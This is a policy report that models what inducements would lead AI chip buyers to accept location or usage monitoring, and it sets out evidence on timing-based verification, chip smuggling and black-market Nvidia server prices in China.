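# Can inducements outweigh the value of unmonitored AI compute?

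## What monitored chips, unmonitored chips and inducements are

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence, mostly the multiplication of large tables of numbers. The chips that matter here are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Most come from the American company Nvidia, which names them by generation: Hopper (including the H100), then Blackwell (including the B300), then Vera Rubin. Companies usually buy GPUs in servers of eight and link many servers together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as a typical number for training a leading AI model, which comes to at least 12,500 servers.

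The United States has restricted sales of the most capable chips to China since October 2022, to keep adversaries from developing advanced AI. Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy and send across a border, because they are physical objects that pass through a handful of firms, most of them in countries allied with the United States. But export rules govern sales, and chips can move afterwards. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the American controls assume somebody can check where a chip went and who uses it, but provide no way to do so. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, reports that the agency in charge, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has a small budget and outdated technology.

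Diversion, the movement of legally bought chips to buyers or countries that are not allowed to have them, is no longer in dispute. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denying in 2025 that there was any evidence of it. By December 2026, Huang had acknowledged that people were smuggling the company's chips abroad, according to eNCA's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026).

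In this report, a monitored chip is one sold with a feature or condition that lets a vendor or government see where it is or how its owner uses it. An unmonitored chip has no such feature or condition. An inducement is anything of value that goes only to buyers who accept monitoring, and the required inducement is the smallest one that makes a given buyer prefer the monitored chip. Its size depends mainly on what the monitoring would disclose.

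### Location, amount of use and kind of use

A government may monitor where a chip is, how much computing it does, or what the computing is for. These three levels of monitoring differ greatly in how intrusive they are and how ready the technology is.

Monitoring location is the mildest form and the closest to wide use. Cloud companies, which rent out computing by the hour, already record much of what a regulator would want to know about the amount of use, including chip-hours, type of chip, power draw and network traffic. Ansari rates those records as usable now, though they cover only rented chips. Electricity meters give a rough measure of use at any large site, but power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other computing, such as a climate simulation. The direct method would be on-chip metering, in which the chip counts its own operations. The H100 already contains such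 counters, intended for debugging, but a meter that a regulator could rely on is much further off. According to one estimate that Ansari cites, chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and it would take four more years for enough of the world's chips to have it.

Determining what a chip is used for is harder still. Software can infer from power, network and memory activity whether a job is AI training, and classifiers have reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs when the cloud operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested the method when the customer does not cooperate. Even a perfect classifier of this type would only separate training from other work, so it could not distinguish a medical model from a military one. O'Gara and colleagues discuss more ambitious schemes, in which a developer could prove what data or training techniques it used without handing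 over the model, but they treat these as open research. Avellar suggests a more modest check, in which exporters compare a customer's declared purpose with corporate records.

Real products span more than one level, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the main example. In its announcement of 30 November 2026, Nvidia presented the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. But Nvidia's technical introduction describes a free fleet-management service whose software agent reports power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth and faults. Utilisation roughly measures how much the chips are used, so a buyer who turns the tool down may object strongly to disclosing how busy its machines are but not to disclosing where they are. The agent is open-source and read-only, so it cannot change the customer's settings, and it collects data about the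 machine rather than the customer's files. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will get any of the data outside audits, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

### How timing-based location verification works

The method works because no signal travels faster than light. A landmark server, at a place the regulator knows, sends a message to the chip. The chip answers with a cryptographic signature that only that chip can produce, and the server measures how long the answer took. If the round trip lasts *t* seconds and light travels at speed *c*, the chip can be no further away than *ct*/2. An answer within ten milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur receives one, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away. Using several landmarks narrows the area, at best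 to about 20 miles, according to a CSET figure reported by Voltgrid News. That is usually enough to identify the country, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres. The regulator does not learn who is using the chip, what job it is running or what data it holds, so it cannot tell a Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia from a Malaysian company using the same chip. The method also gives little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse that have not yet been switched on.

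Fleet Intelligence uses such delays alongside its other data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared timing checks with inventory tools and with mail-in and video inspections. It judged timing checks backed by physical inspections the most robust option, but warned that this option had significant shortcomings that had received too little attention. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that setting up a software-only version and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million, a small sum by the industry's standards. The Chip Security Act, still a bill in the US Congress, would accept timing signals, inspections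 or company attestations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

### Where unmonitored compute comes from

The most plentiful alternative for a buyer who dislikes the check is probably older stock, meaning chips that Nvidia sold before any condition applied. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, according to a company disclosure that the research group Epoch AI uses to test its own sales estimates. Fleet Intelligence covers "over 100,000" GPUs. If the true number is close to that, it is under 2% of the October 2025 total, and Nvidia has sold many more chips since. For buyers who need the newest hardware, older stock becomes a worse alternative each year as new generations come out.

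Smuggled chips are the second source. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, in August 2026 over the illegal sale of 130 B300 servers to Chinese customers. At eight chips per server, that is about a thousand chips. This is a small part of the trade, for which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

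Chinese chips, chiefly from Huawei, lie outside any American scheme. The label "Chinese" is a little loose, because Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Chinese developers have preferred American hardware when they could get it. As of mid-2025, only two of the 22 notable models built entirely in China had been trained on Chinese chips, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). CNAS, a Washington think tank, attributes the preference to American chips' better performance, larger supply and more mature software, all of which can change.

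### The four kinds of inducement

The four inducements that governments and vendors can offer are a faster licence, a larger quota, a subsidy, and better service from the vendor. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia wants 500 eight-chip servers. With a faster licence, BIS would answer its application in three weeks instead of six months if the company agreed to location checks. A larger quota would let it buy 1,000 servers instead of 500. A subsidy might be a government payment of 5% of the purchase price.

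Vendor service is already used as an inducement. In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A company could decline to register and forgo the status.

That arrangement changed within the month. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Voltgrid News interprets this as turning an option into a condition of buying, though Nvidia has not given a start date or said what happens to companies that refuse. The two rules would produce different evidence about buyers. A company that registered to gain partner status showed that it valued the status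 more than any drawbacks of being tracked. If a company registers because it must, that shows only that it prefers tracked Nvidia chips to no new Nvidia chips, which is evidence of how much it values the chips. Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is of this second kind, and it is easy to misread as showing that buyers hardly mind being monitored.

### Five types of buyer

Some chip buyers are hard to class as either legitimate or evasion-minded. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation in November 2026 found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips on to other companies in Southeast Asia. Such a company is a US business, a Chinese-owned business and a middleman, and the inducement it would need to accept a monitored chip depends on which of these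 roles earns its money. Five types of buyer are enough to separate the main motives.

Ordinary commercial buyers want computing power and have no particular reason to hide where their chips are. Two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, tried Fleet Intelligence early, and Lambda's chief scientific officer praised its fault alerts. The praise appears in Nvidia's own publicity, so it should carry less weight, but some owners would accept monitoring without an inducement because they find the service useful.

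Some lawful buyers dislike the check because they are wary of foreign control. A ministry or a national telecoms company may fear that a foreign power that can locate its chips will later be able to switch them off. Nvidia says that its GPUs contain no kill switches or backdoors, but the fear has some basis. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that would work only with a current licence, and the possibility of deactivating chips that turn up in barred countries. A Reuters story, relayed in heise online's *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers*, gave buyers another reason for concern by reporting that US authorities had hidden trackers in some server shipments.

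The rule bars some firms because of where they are or who owns them, even if they want chips for something as harmless as a shopping assistant. Universities are in this group too. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, lists university purchases among the ways restricted Nvidia chips still reach China.

Intermediaries who divert chips have no use for the computing themselves. They profit from the gap between the legal price and what an excluded buyer will pay. The Taiwanese prosecutors describe a scheme of this kind.

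The last group is buyers whose intended use is itself forbidden, such as weapons laboratories. There is little public evidence about them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that Nvidia chips have been found in Chinese military systems.

The same check costs these buyers quite different things:

| Type of buyer | Cost of a location check | Cost of a check on kind of use |
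|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial | Some installation work | Risk to trade secrets and customers' privacy |
| Lawful but wary of foreign control | Dependence on a foreign company or government | The same, plus foreign insight into national projects |
| Excluded because of nationality | Loss of the chip if it is in a barred country | Small for harmless work, if a seller could then lawfully supply them |
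| Intermediary | Loss of the resale profit | Little more, since they do not run the chips |
| Forbidden use | Depends on where the chip is | Exposure of the forbidden work |

The label "evasion-minded" would cover the last three rows, but those buyers differ in whether they would accept inspection, which is the difference that matters most for policy. An excluded firm with harmless plans might gladly accept close inspection of its work in exchange for a legal supply of chips. The weapons laboratory would not, because it buys unmonitored chips to avoid inspection. The label "legitimate" is also too broad, because a faster licence may appeal strongly to a neocloud but do nothing for a ministry that worries about who can switch off its chips.

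## A model of the buyer's choice

A simple model can put a buyer's reasons for accepting or refusing monitoring into money. Suppose a buyer can choose between one monitored server and one unmonitored server. If it takes the monitored server, it gets the value of using it (*Vg*, with *g* for "governed"), pays its price (*Pg*), bears a loss from being monitored (*m*) and a cost of complying (*c*), and receives the inducement (*S*). Its net gain is:

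*Vg* − *Pg* − *m* − *c* + *S*

If it takes the unmonitored server, it gets the value of using that one (*Vu*), pays its price (*Pu*) and runs a chance *q* of a penalty of size *F*. Its net gain is:

*Vu* − *Pu* − *qF*

The buyer accepts monitoring when the monitored server leaves it at least as well off as the unmonitored one. Solving for *S* gives:

*S* ≥ (*m* + *c*) − (*Vg* − *Vu*) − (*Pu* − *Pg*) − *qF*

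The right-hand side is the required inducement. If it is negative, the buyer would take the monitored server with no inducement at all.

### What the terms stand for

The loss from being monitored, *m*, is the most the buyer would pay to have the same server without the check. It includes the drawbacks already listed for each type of buyer, such as leaked trade secrets and lost resale profits, and depends on both the buyer and the check.

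The compliance cost, *c*, covers installation, staff time and interruptions. It is probably small for timing-based location checks. Avellar puts the cost of a network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If Nvidia passed all of that on to the owners of the 100,000 or so GPUs in Fleet Intelligence, the owner of an eight-chip server would pay $200 to $1,000 a year. Other checks interrupt work more. Avellar also considers random return requests, which would give an owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship a chosen chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office.

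*Vg* − *Vu* is the monitored server's advantage in use. It is large when the monitored server is a new model and the alternative is an old one, and it may include repairs and software support. If the vendor offers better service only to buyers who accept monitoring, that service is an inducement and belongs in *S*, so an analyst must not also count it in *Vg* − *Vu*.

The extra price of the unmonitored server, *Pu* − *Pg*, is usually negative for older stock and positive for smuggled hardware. The expected penalty, *qF*, is zero for older chips the buyer owns lawfully, since nobody can punish a company for using them.

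### A worked example

The figures below are invented, and all are in dollars per server.

| Case | *m* | *c* | *Vg* − *Vu* | *Pu* − *Pg* | *qF* | Required inducement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild objection | 20,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | −50,000 | 0 | −25,000 |
| Strong objection | 200,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | −50,000 | 0 | 155,000 |
| Strong objection, with a risk of penalty | 200,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | −50,000 | 50,000 | 105,000 |
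| Strong objection, expensive alternative | 200,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 0 | −195,000 |

The buyer with a mild objection loses $25,000 by accepting monitoring and could save $50,000 by choosing the unmonitored server. But the monitored server is worth $100,000 more in use, so the buyer chooses it and is $25,000 better off. If *m* rises to $200,000 and nothing else changes, the required inducement is $155,000. The buyer's choice changes at an *m* of $45,000.

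When the unmonitored server costs $300,000 more instead of $50,000 less, the buyer with a strong objection needs no inducement. It accepts monitoring because avoiding it is now too expensive, though it dislikes monitoring as much as before, so we can infer little about *m* from acceptance alone.

The buyer can also buy neither server. For the monitored server to be worth buying at all, *S* must be at least *m* + *c* − (*Vg* − *Pg*). This condition rarely matters for companies that make large profits from computing, but it could matter for a ministry with only a vague plan for its chips.

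### How penalties change the choice

Economists have studied the term *qF* for more than fifty years. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968, treats lawbreaking as an ordinary choice under risk. A person breaks the law when that brings a higher expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. The expected utility of the offence is *qU*(*Y* − *F*) + (1 − *q*)*U*(*Y*), where *Y* is the offender's gain and *U* is the utility of money.

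A buyer that is indifferent to risk considers only the average outcome, so it treats a 10% chance of a $500,000 penalty like a certain loss of $50,000. That penalty would cut the required inducement in the example from $155,000 to $105,000. A cautious company would accept less than $105,000 because it fears the gamble more than the certain loss, while a buyer that enjoys risk would demand more.

Becker showed that attitudes to risk also affect how a government should deter offenders. People who like risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment, while people who avoid risk respond more to a larger penalty. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes, including burglary and car theft, in which the chance of conviction usually had a stronger effect than the size of the penalty. Companies that resell servers may respond differently, but if they follow the same pattern, extra investigators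 will deter them better than heavier fines.

The chance of punishment for diverting chips seems to have been low so far, and punishment has been slow. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over 5G networks, describes two California cases. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people over exports that allegedly began in October 2022. In October 2026 officers arrested the owner of a server business, who allegedly sent more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Investigators had to reconstruct both schemes from shipping and payment records. For comparison, an estimated $1 billion of Nvidia GPUs reportedly reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025.

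A new law might not raise the odds of a penalty much. According to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), very few additional people or companies would face penalties under the bill. But penalties would also be few if the law deterred most smugglers, so the estimate doesn't show how much smuggling would continue.

The size of the penalty varies as much as its likelihood. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a set of proposals for managing advanced AI, lists fines, criminal charges and a ban on future shipments. A shipment ban could cost a growing cloud company more than any fine, because it would lose the profit on every server it had planned to buy, but a shell company set up for a single deal has no future shipments to lose. The penalty also depends on where the reseller is. American law applies to foreign resellers, and BIS can impose civil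 penalties on them by itself, but Avellar notes that criminal cases depend on indictment and extradition.

Buyers can also comply in part. In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modelled a taxpayer who chooses how much income to declare. If the tax rate is *t*, and the authorities find hidden income with probability *q* and charge a penalty rate *r* on it, the taxpayer hides at least some income whenever *qr* is less than *t*. The equivalent for chips is a cloud company that registers nine servers and leaves a tenth server unregistered. With no inducement, it will hide that server if the expected penalty is smaller than everything it would lose by letting the server be monitored.

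This calculation does not explain why some people never cheat, even when they could expect to gain from it. Sandmo's later review, *An Evasive Topic*, considers other accounts of taxpayers' preferences that might explain who evades tax. Some chip buyers would likewise refuse smuggled hardware at any price because they respect the law or fear for their reputation. For them, *qF* understates the drawbacks of the unmonitored server.

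### Two cases where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that the buyer is allowed to buy the monitored server. If export rules bar a company from buying monitored chips, even doubling the subsidy for them would not affect it. The government would first have to change the rule on who can buy. Permission to buy might be worth so much to the company that it would accept monitoring with no further inducement.

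The formula also stops being useful when monitoring would end the buyer's intended use, because *m* then equals the whole value of the server. Suppose the monitored server in the example costs $400,000 and is worth $1 million in use, while the unmonitored one costs $350,000 and is worth $900,000. For a weapons laboratory that could do none of its work under monitoring, *m* would be $1 million and the formula gives a required inducement of $955,000. The government would have to cover the server's full price and pay the laboratory another $555,000.

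Even that sum might achieve nothing, because the laboratory could leave the monitored server idle, or run harmless jobs on it, and spend the money on unmonitored hardware. It might also accept the check and then defeat it. Avellar describes a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly shipped real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. A buyer who expects to fool the inspectors will accept monitoring for a small payment, since the monitoring will restrict it little.

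### Why the black-market premium does not measure *m*

The black-market premium is the price of a smuggled server minus its ordinary legal price. It is a poor measure of what buyers will pay to escape monitoring, because most buyers of smuggled servers in China had no legal offer of the same server, monitored or not. They were choosing between a smuggled server, a weaker Chinese one, rented computing abroad, and nothing. The most they would pay depends on how much better the smuggled server is than those alternatives. A firm with harmless plans might therefore pay the same premium as a weapons laboratory.

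The premium also reflects the smugglers' work, expenses and risk. Becker reasoned that if theft were a competitive industry, the value of the stolen goods would roughly equal the value of what the thieves put in, including their time, the time they could expect to spend in prison, their capital and compensation for risk. Similarly, part of the premium on a smuggled server pays the people who forge the paperwork and might go to jail. If police became better at catching them, the premium could rise without any buyer caring more about privacy.

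The premium is part of *Pu* − *Pg* in the formula. It lowers the required inducement because the buyer would save the full premium by switching to a legal server. A higher premium therefore makes a legal monitored offer more attractive, provided that the rules let the buyer accept it and the check would not end the buyer's work.

A premium would be evidence about *m* if the buyer had turned down a lawful monitored server to pay it. Suppose a company pays $300,000 more for an unmonitored server that is worth $100,000 less in use. It faces no risk of penalty and was offered no inducement to choose the monitored server. Its *m* and *c* must then add up to at least $400,000.

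### How an offer sorts buyers

A government cannot observe a buyer's *m*, but it can learn something about it from which offers the buyer accepts. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, analysed this process, called self-selection, for insurance. In their model, customers know how likely they are to have an accident, but insurers do not. If insurers sell full cover at a high rate and limited cover at a lower one, high-risk customers choose full cover and low-risk customers settle for limited cover, so customers reveal their risk by what they buy. For this to work, the cheaper contract has to be limited enough that high-risk customers do not want it.

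An inducement can sort chip buyers in a similar way. In the example, a payment of $50,000 would attract the buyer with a mild objection but not the one that needs $155,000. A payment of $160,000 would attract both. The government would not learn which was which, but it would be monitoring both, which may be what it wanted.

Refusing a monitored chip is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a wary ministry and a smuggler might both refuse. Similarly, in a consumer experiment reported in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, Lin (2021) found that people who stood to gain from disclosing their income were more likely to keep it private, so withholding data does not always mean that it would count against the person.

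Rothschild and Stiglitz assumed that each customer buys only one insurance contract, an assumption they called objectionable. The assumption fits chips badly because a company can run ordinary jobs on monitored servers and sensitive ones on unmonitored servers. The company would collect the inducement and reveal little. A government could make the inducement depend on the company's whole fleet, but it would then need a way to find undeclared servers.

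Because high-risk customers exist, the sorting in their model leaves low-risk customers with less cover than they want, and the high-risk customers gain nothing from this. Similarly, honest chip buyers bear *m* and *c* because other buyers divert chips.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that subsidised access to monitored cloud computing would keep a larger share of AI work where auditors could examine it, but that people who specifically want to evade oversight would still go elsewhere. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, and it agrees with the formula, which implies that inducements have little effect on buyers whose *m* is very large.

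### Paying buyers who would have complied anyway

Suppose companies with a mild objection to monitoring want 900 servers, and companies with a strong objection want 100. With no payment, the government would get 900 monitored servers. To get the other 100, it must offer $155,000 per server, and if every buyer can claim the offer, it pays $155 million. That is $1.55 million for each additional monitored server, ten times what the companies with a strong objection needed per server.

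Paying only the reluctant companies would cost $15.5 million, but the government cannot tell who they are. If it announced that it would pay reluctant buyers, the buyers of the other 900 servers would act reluctant too. Paying only for servers that are still unmonitored would have a similar effect, because companies would learn to hold out for a better offer.

In Lin's experiment, the average consumer's basic taste for privacy was worth between $0.14 and $2.37 per item of personal data. But a company that wanted a representative set of profiles would have had to pay up to $29.72 per person, because it would have needed to persuade the people who value privacy most. Car insurers that offer discounts for monitored driving face a related problem, since safer drivers are the most likely to sign up.

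A government can reduce this waste by offering things that cost it less than they are worth to buyers. The Congressional Budget Office puts the average cost of a BIS employee at $240,000 a year, so ten more licensing officers would cost about as much each year as fifteen payments of $155,000. If the officers shortened the wait for hundreds of buyers, it would matter less that many of those buyers would have complied anyway. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests another cheap reward: companies with strong compliance records could earn exemptions from licensing if they reported every resale or relocation of a chip.

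The government could also offer legal protection. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose that outsiders vote on how much computing an AI agent may use. They concede that commercial platforms may have no business reason to accept such control, so they propose capping the liability of platforms that do. A cloud company might value similar protection from liability for what its customers do with monitored chips. This would cost the government little up front, but people harmed by those customers might recover less compensation.

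Penalties avoid the problem because they fall only on buyers who choose illegal unmonitored hardware. In the formula, a dollar of expected penalty reduces the required inducement by a dollar, and the government does not have to give that dollar to the owners of the 900 servers who needed no persuading. But penalties do nothing about older chips that companies own lawfully.

### Ways of estimating *m*

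An analyst can at least look for prices or costs for the other terms in the formula. The term *m* is harder to estimate, partly because it combines two kinds of preference for privacy that Lin distinguishes. An intrinsic preference is for privacy for its own sake, while an instrumental one comes from the losses people expect if others learn the information. Lin credits the distinction to Becker, who wrote in 1980 that people also object to intrusion because "privacy raises the probability that their crimes would succeed".

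A ministry that resents having to report to a foreign power has something like an intrinsic preference for unmonitored compute. The preference is instrumental for a smuggler, and also for a cloud company that fears a leak of its customers' data. A credible promise about who will see the data could reduce the cloud company's *m*, but it might do little to reduce the ministry's.

The most direct way to estimate *m* is a stated-preference survey, which would describe a monitored and an unmonitored version of the same server and ask companies what price difference would make them switch. This method can isolate *m* from other factors, but companies face no penalty for answering falsely. A company that hopes for a subsidy will exaggerate its objection, while a diverter may say that it has nothing to hide. The wording also matters, because a buyer may name a modest sum when asked what it would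 pay to remove a check and a much larger one when asked how much compensation it would need to accept the check.

Observed choices are more credible because real money is at stake, but each one gives only a limit on *m*. If a buyer accepts a monitored server, *m* is at most the benefits of that choice minus the compliance cost, and if it refuses, *m* is at least that amount. These limits are useful only if the analyst knows the other terms. Suppose a company turns down a monitored server because an unmonitored one would arrive three months sooner. An analyst who did not know about the delivery date would attribute the refusal to privacy and overestimate *m*.

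Analysts use structural models to try to separate the terms statistically. They write equations for how buyers choose, then find the values that best fit many observed decisions. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, did this with records of more than a million American drivers, some of whom had let an insurer track their driving in return for possible discounts. They jointly estimated the drivers' risk, reluctance to change insurers and dislike of monitoring, and put the average loss from being monitored at $93. That figure includes the effort of driving more carefully and the bother of deciding, so it probably overstates the loss of privacy alone. Omitting other influences from the equations can distort the estimate in either direction.

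There is much less evidence for chips. There are few large buyers, they negotiate their contracts in private, and their orders all differ somewhat. The most useful evidence would come from buyers who could choose the same chip with or without monitoring, at known prices. Nvidia's registration scheme in Southeast Asia came fairly close to these conditions while it was still optional.

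## The price of smuggled Nvidia servers in China

China's black market for Nvidia servers has produced a long run of prices, which Nvidia's registration scheme in Southeast Asia did not. These prices show how much a lawful offer would save buyers who have none, though they don't directly measure *m*, the loss from being monitored. They rose five- or sixfold in about a year, and the timing of that rise helps show what causes the premium.

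### Prices from July 2025 to December 2026

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese vendors were openly advertising servers built on the B200, the Blackwell chip that came before the B300. A server with eight B200s cost 3 million to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000), about 50% above the standard price, according to DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*.

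B300 servers, which began shipping that September, were at first a better bargain. At the end of 2025 they cost about 4 million yuan in China and about $500,000 in the United States, according to *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters story carried by The Standard. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is a premium of about 14%. China charges 13% value-added tax on ordinary imports, so a smuggled B300 server may have cost little more than a lawfully imported one would have.

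A smuggled Nvidia server cost about 7 million yuan in China by April 2026. In June the Financial Times found a price above 8 million yuan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), reported asking prices above 17 million yuan in Shenzhen on 10 October. Downing's (2026) *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* gave a price of $2.8 million in early November. The highest figure, $3.4 million, is from the Washington Post, as cited in Ferreira's (2026) *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. A week later, 方's (2026) *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* cited a South China Morning Post figure of $3 million.

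| Date | Server | Price in China | Price in the US | Premium | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | $420,000–$490,000 | About $300,000 | 50% | Financial Times, via DIGITIMES |
| End of 2025 | B300 | $570,000 | $500,000 | 14% | Reuters, via The Standard |
| April 2026 | B300 | $1 million | $550,000 | 80% | Reuters, via The Standard |
| June 2026 | B300 | Over $1.1 million | $400,000–$550,000 | 100–175% | Financial Times, via Tom's Hardware |
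| 10 October 2026 | B300 | $2.5 million | $550,000 | 360% | 财经杂志 |
| Early November 2026 | B300 | $2.8 million | $500,000–$600,000 | 370–460% | Downing |
| Late November to early December 2026 | B300 | $3.0–$3.4 million | $500,000–$600,000 | 400–580% | Washington Post, via Ferreira; South China Morning Post, via 方 |

The US price for June is a range because the Financial Times reported nearly $400,000, while Reuters had reported $550,000 two months earlier. In dollars, the premium grew from about $70,000 at the end of 2025 to between $2.4 million and $2.9 million a year later.

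The figures from October onwards are asking prices for unverified hardware, and perhaps nobody has paid them. Caijing followed one broker, Zhou Zijie, who flew to Shenzhen in August and went to a hotel because of online rumours that an owner of B300s was staying there. Forty or fifty people were waiting, and every one Zhou asked was another broker. After two months he had not closed a deal. When dozens of brokers advertise the same few servers, the number of quotes rises without any increase in hardware. This may explain a contradiction in the reports. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) describes B300 servers still on offer in China in late November, but resellers told the South China Morning Post about a week later that they had run out.

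### How much rental the same money would buy

A B300 chip rented for $7.19 an hour on 24 November 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. The rate was $7.72 at the end of October and $4.55 a year earlier. These figures come from Liquid Compute, a New York startup that is building an exchange for computing capacity. At $7.19, renting eight chips for a year costs:

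8 × $7.19 × 8,760 hours ≈ $504,000

The $3.0 million to $3.4 million that a Shenzhen seller asks for one server would therefore pay for six to seven years of rental in the United States. The premium alone would pay for about five or six years. Rent also usually covers electricity and repairs, which the owner of a smuggled server pays for separately. An American company that bought the same server for $550,000 could earn back the price in about 13 months by renting it out at this rate, before running costs.

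Nvidia servers used to rent for less in China than in the United States. In 2024 a server with eight A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, rented for $6 an hour in China and about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. A Financial Times survey found that by June 2026 Chinese rates matched or exceeded American ones. B300 rents in China have risen by nearly 10% since mid-November, while American rents have fallen.

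Purchase prices have risen much faster than rents, though. In April 2026 a B300 server in China cost 7 million yuan to buy and up to 190,000 yuan a month to rent on a one-year contract, so the purchase price equalled about three years' rent. To earn back $3.4 million in four years of non-stop use, each chip would have to bring in $12.13 an hour, about 70% more than the American rate. This is a reason to doubt that many buyers pay the highest quotes. Some might still do so if they expected to resell the server at a good price, since older hardware has held its value. A100 servers rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June.

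Chinese companies could also rent B300s abroad, from operators who could see who was using them, until the November 2026 rule restricted such rentals. A company that bought a smuggled server instead was paying partly to avoid that operator, but also to keep its data in China and to own a machine that no operator could cut off. Even comparing smuggled servers with rented ones therefore doesn't isolate *m*.

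### How many chips smugglers have moved

The number of smuggled chips matters here because a rising price can mean growing demand or shrinking supply. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one H100), with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's. At the upper end, smuggled chips would make up most of China's capacity.

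The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from chips leaving lawful supply chains. Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Suppose the allegations cover 1,000 chips, 80% of them actually reached China, and a quarter of all smuggling is detected. The true total would then be 1,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or 3,200 chips.

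The other calculation multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added about a fifth for chips that bypass these vendors. The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second gives 700,000, which is fairly close considering how much guesswork goes into each.

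The biggest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, though a note gives 10% to 60%. In the example above, a rate of 10% would imply 8,000 chips, and a rate of 80% only 1,000. Two cases, involving Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing capacity in the database, and most of the allegations have not yet been proven in court.

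Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling in 2025 is about three times its figure for 2024. So the premium on a B300 was low at the end of a year in which smuggling probably grew a great deal. The estimate doesn't cover 2026, but traders and industry sources say that supply dried up that year, just as prices rose sharply.

### What the premium pays for

Caijing reported that a contract dated 8 September 2026 offered B300 servers in Shenzhen for 10.3 million yuan each, including tax, with delivery in four to eight weeks. It put the price of servers available immediately at more than 15 million yuan that month.

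| Part of a 15 million yuan price | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| US price of the server ($550,000) | 3.7 |
| Chinese value-added tax | 0.5 |
| Smugglers' costs, risk and profit | 6.1 |
| Immediate delivery | 4.7 |

The breakdown assumes that the importer pays tax on the American price and that both Chinese prices date from about the same time. Prices were rising every week, so some of the 4.7 million yuan may be due to one price being quoted later than the other.

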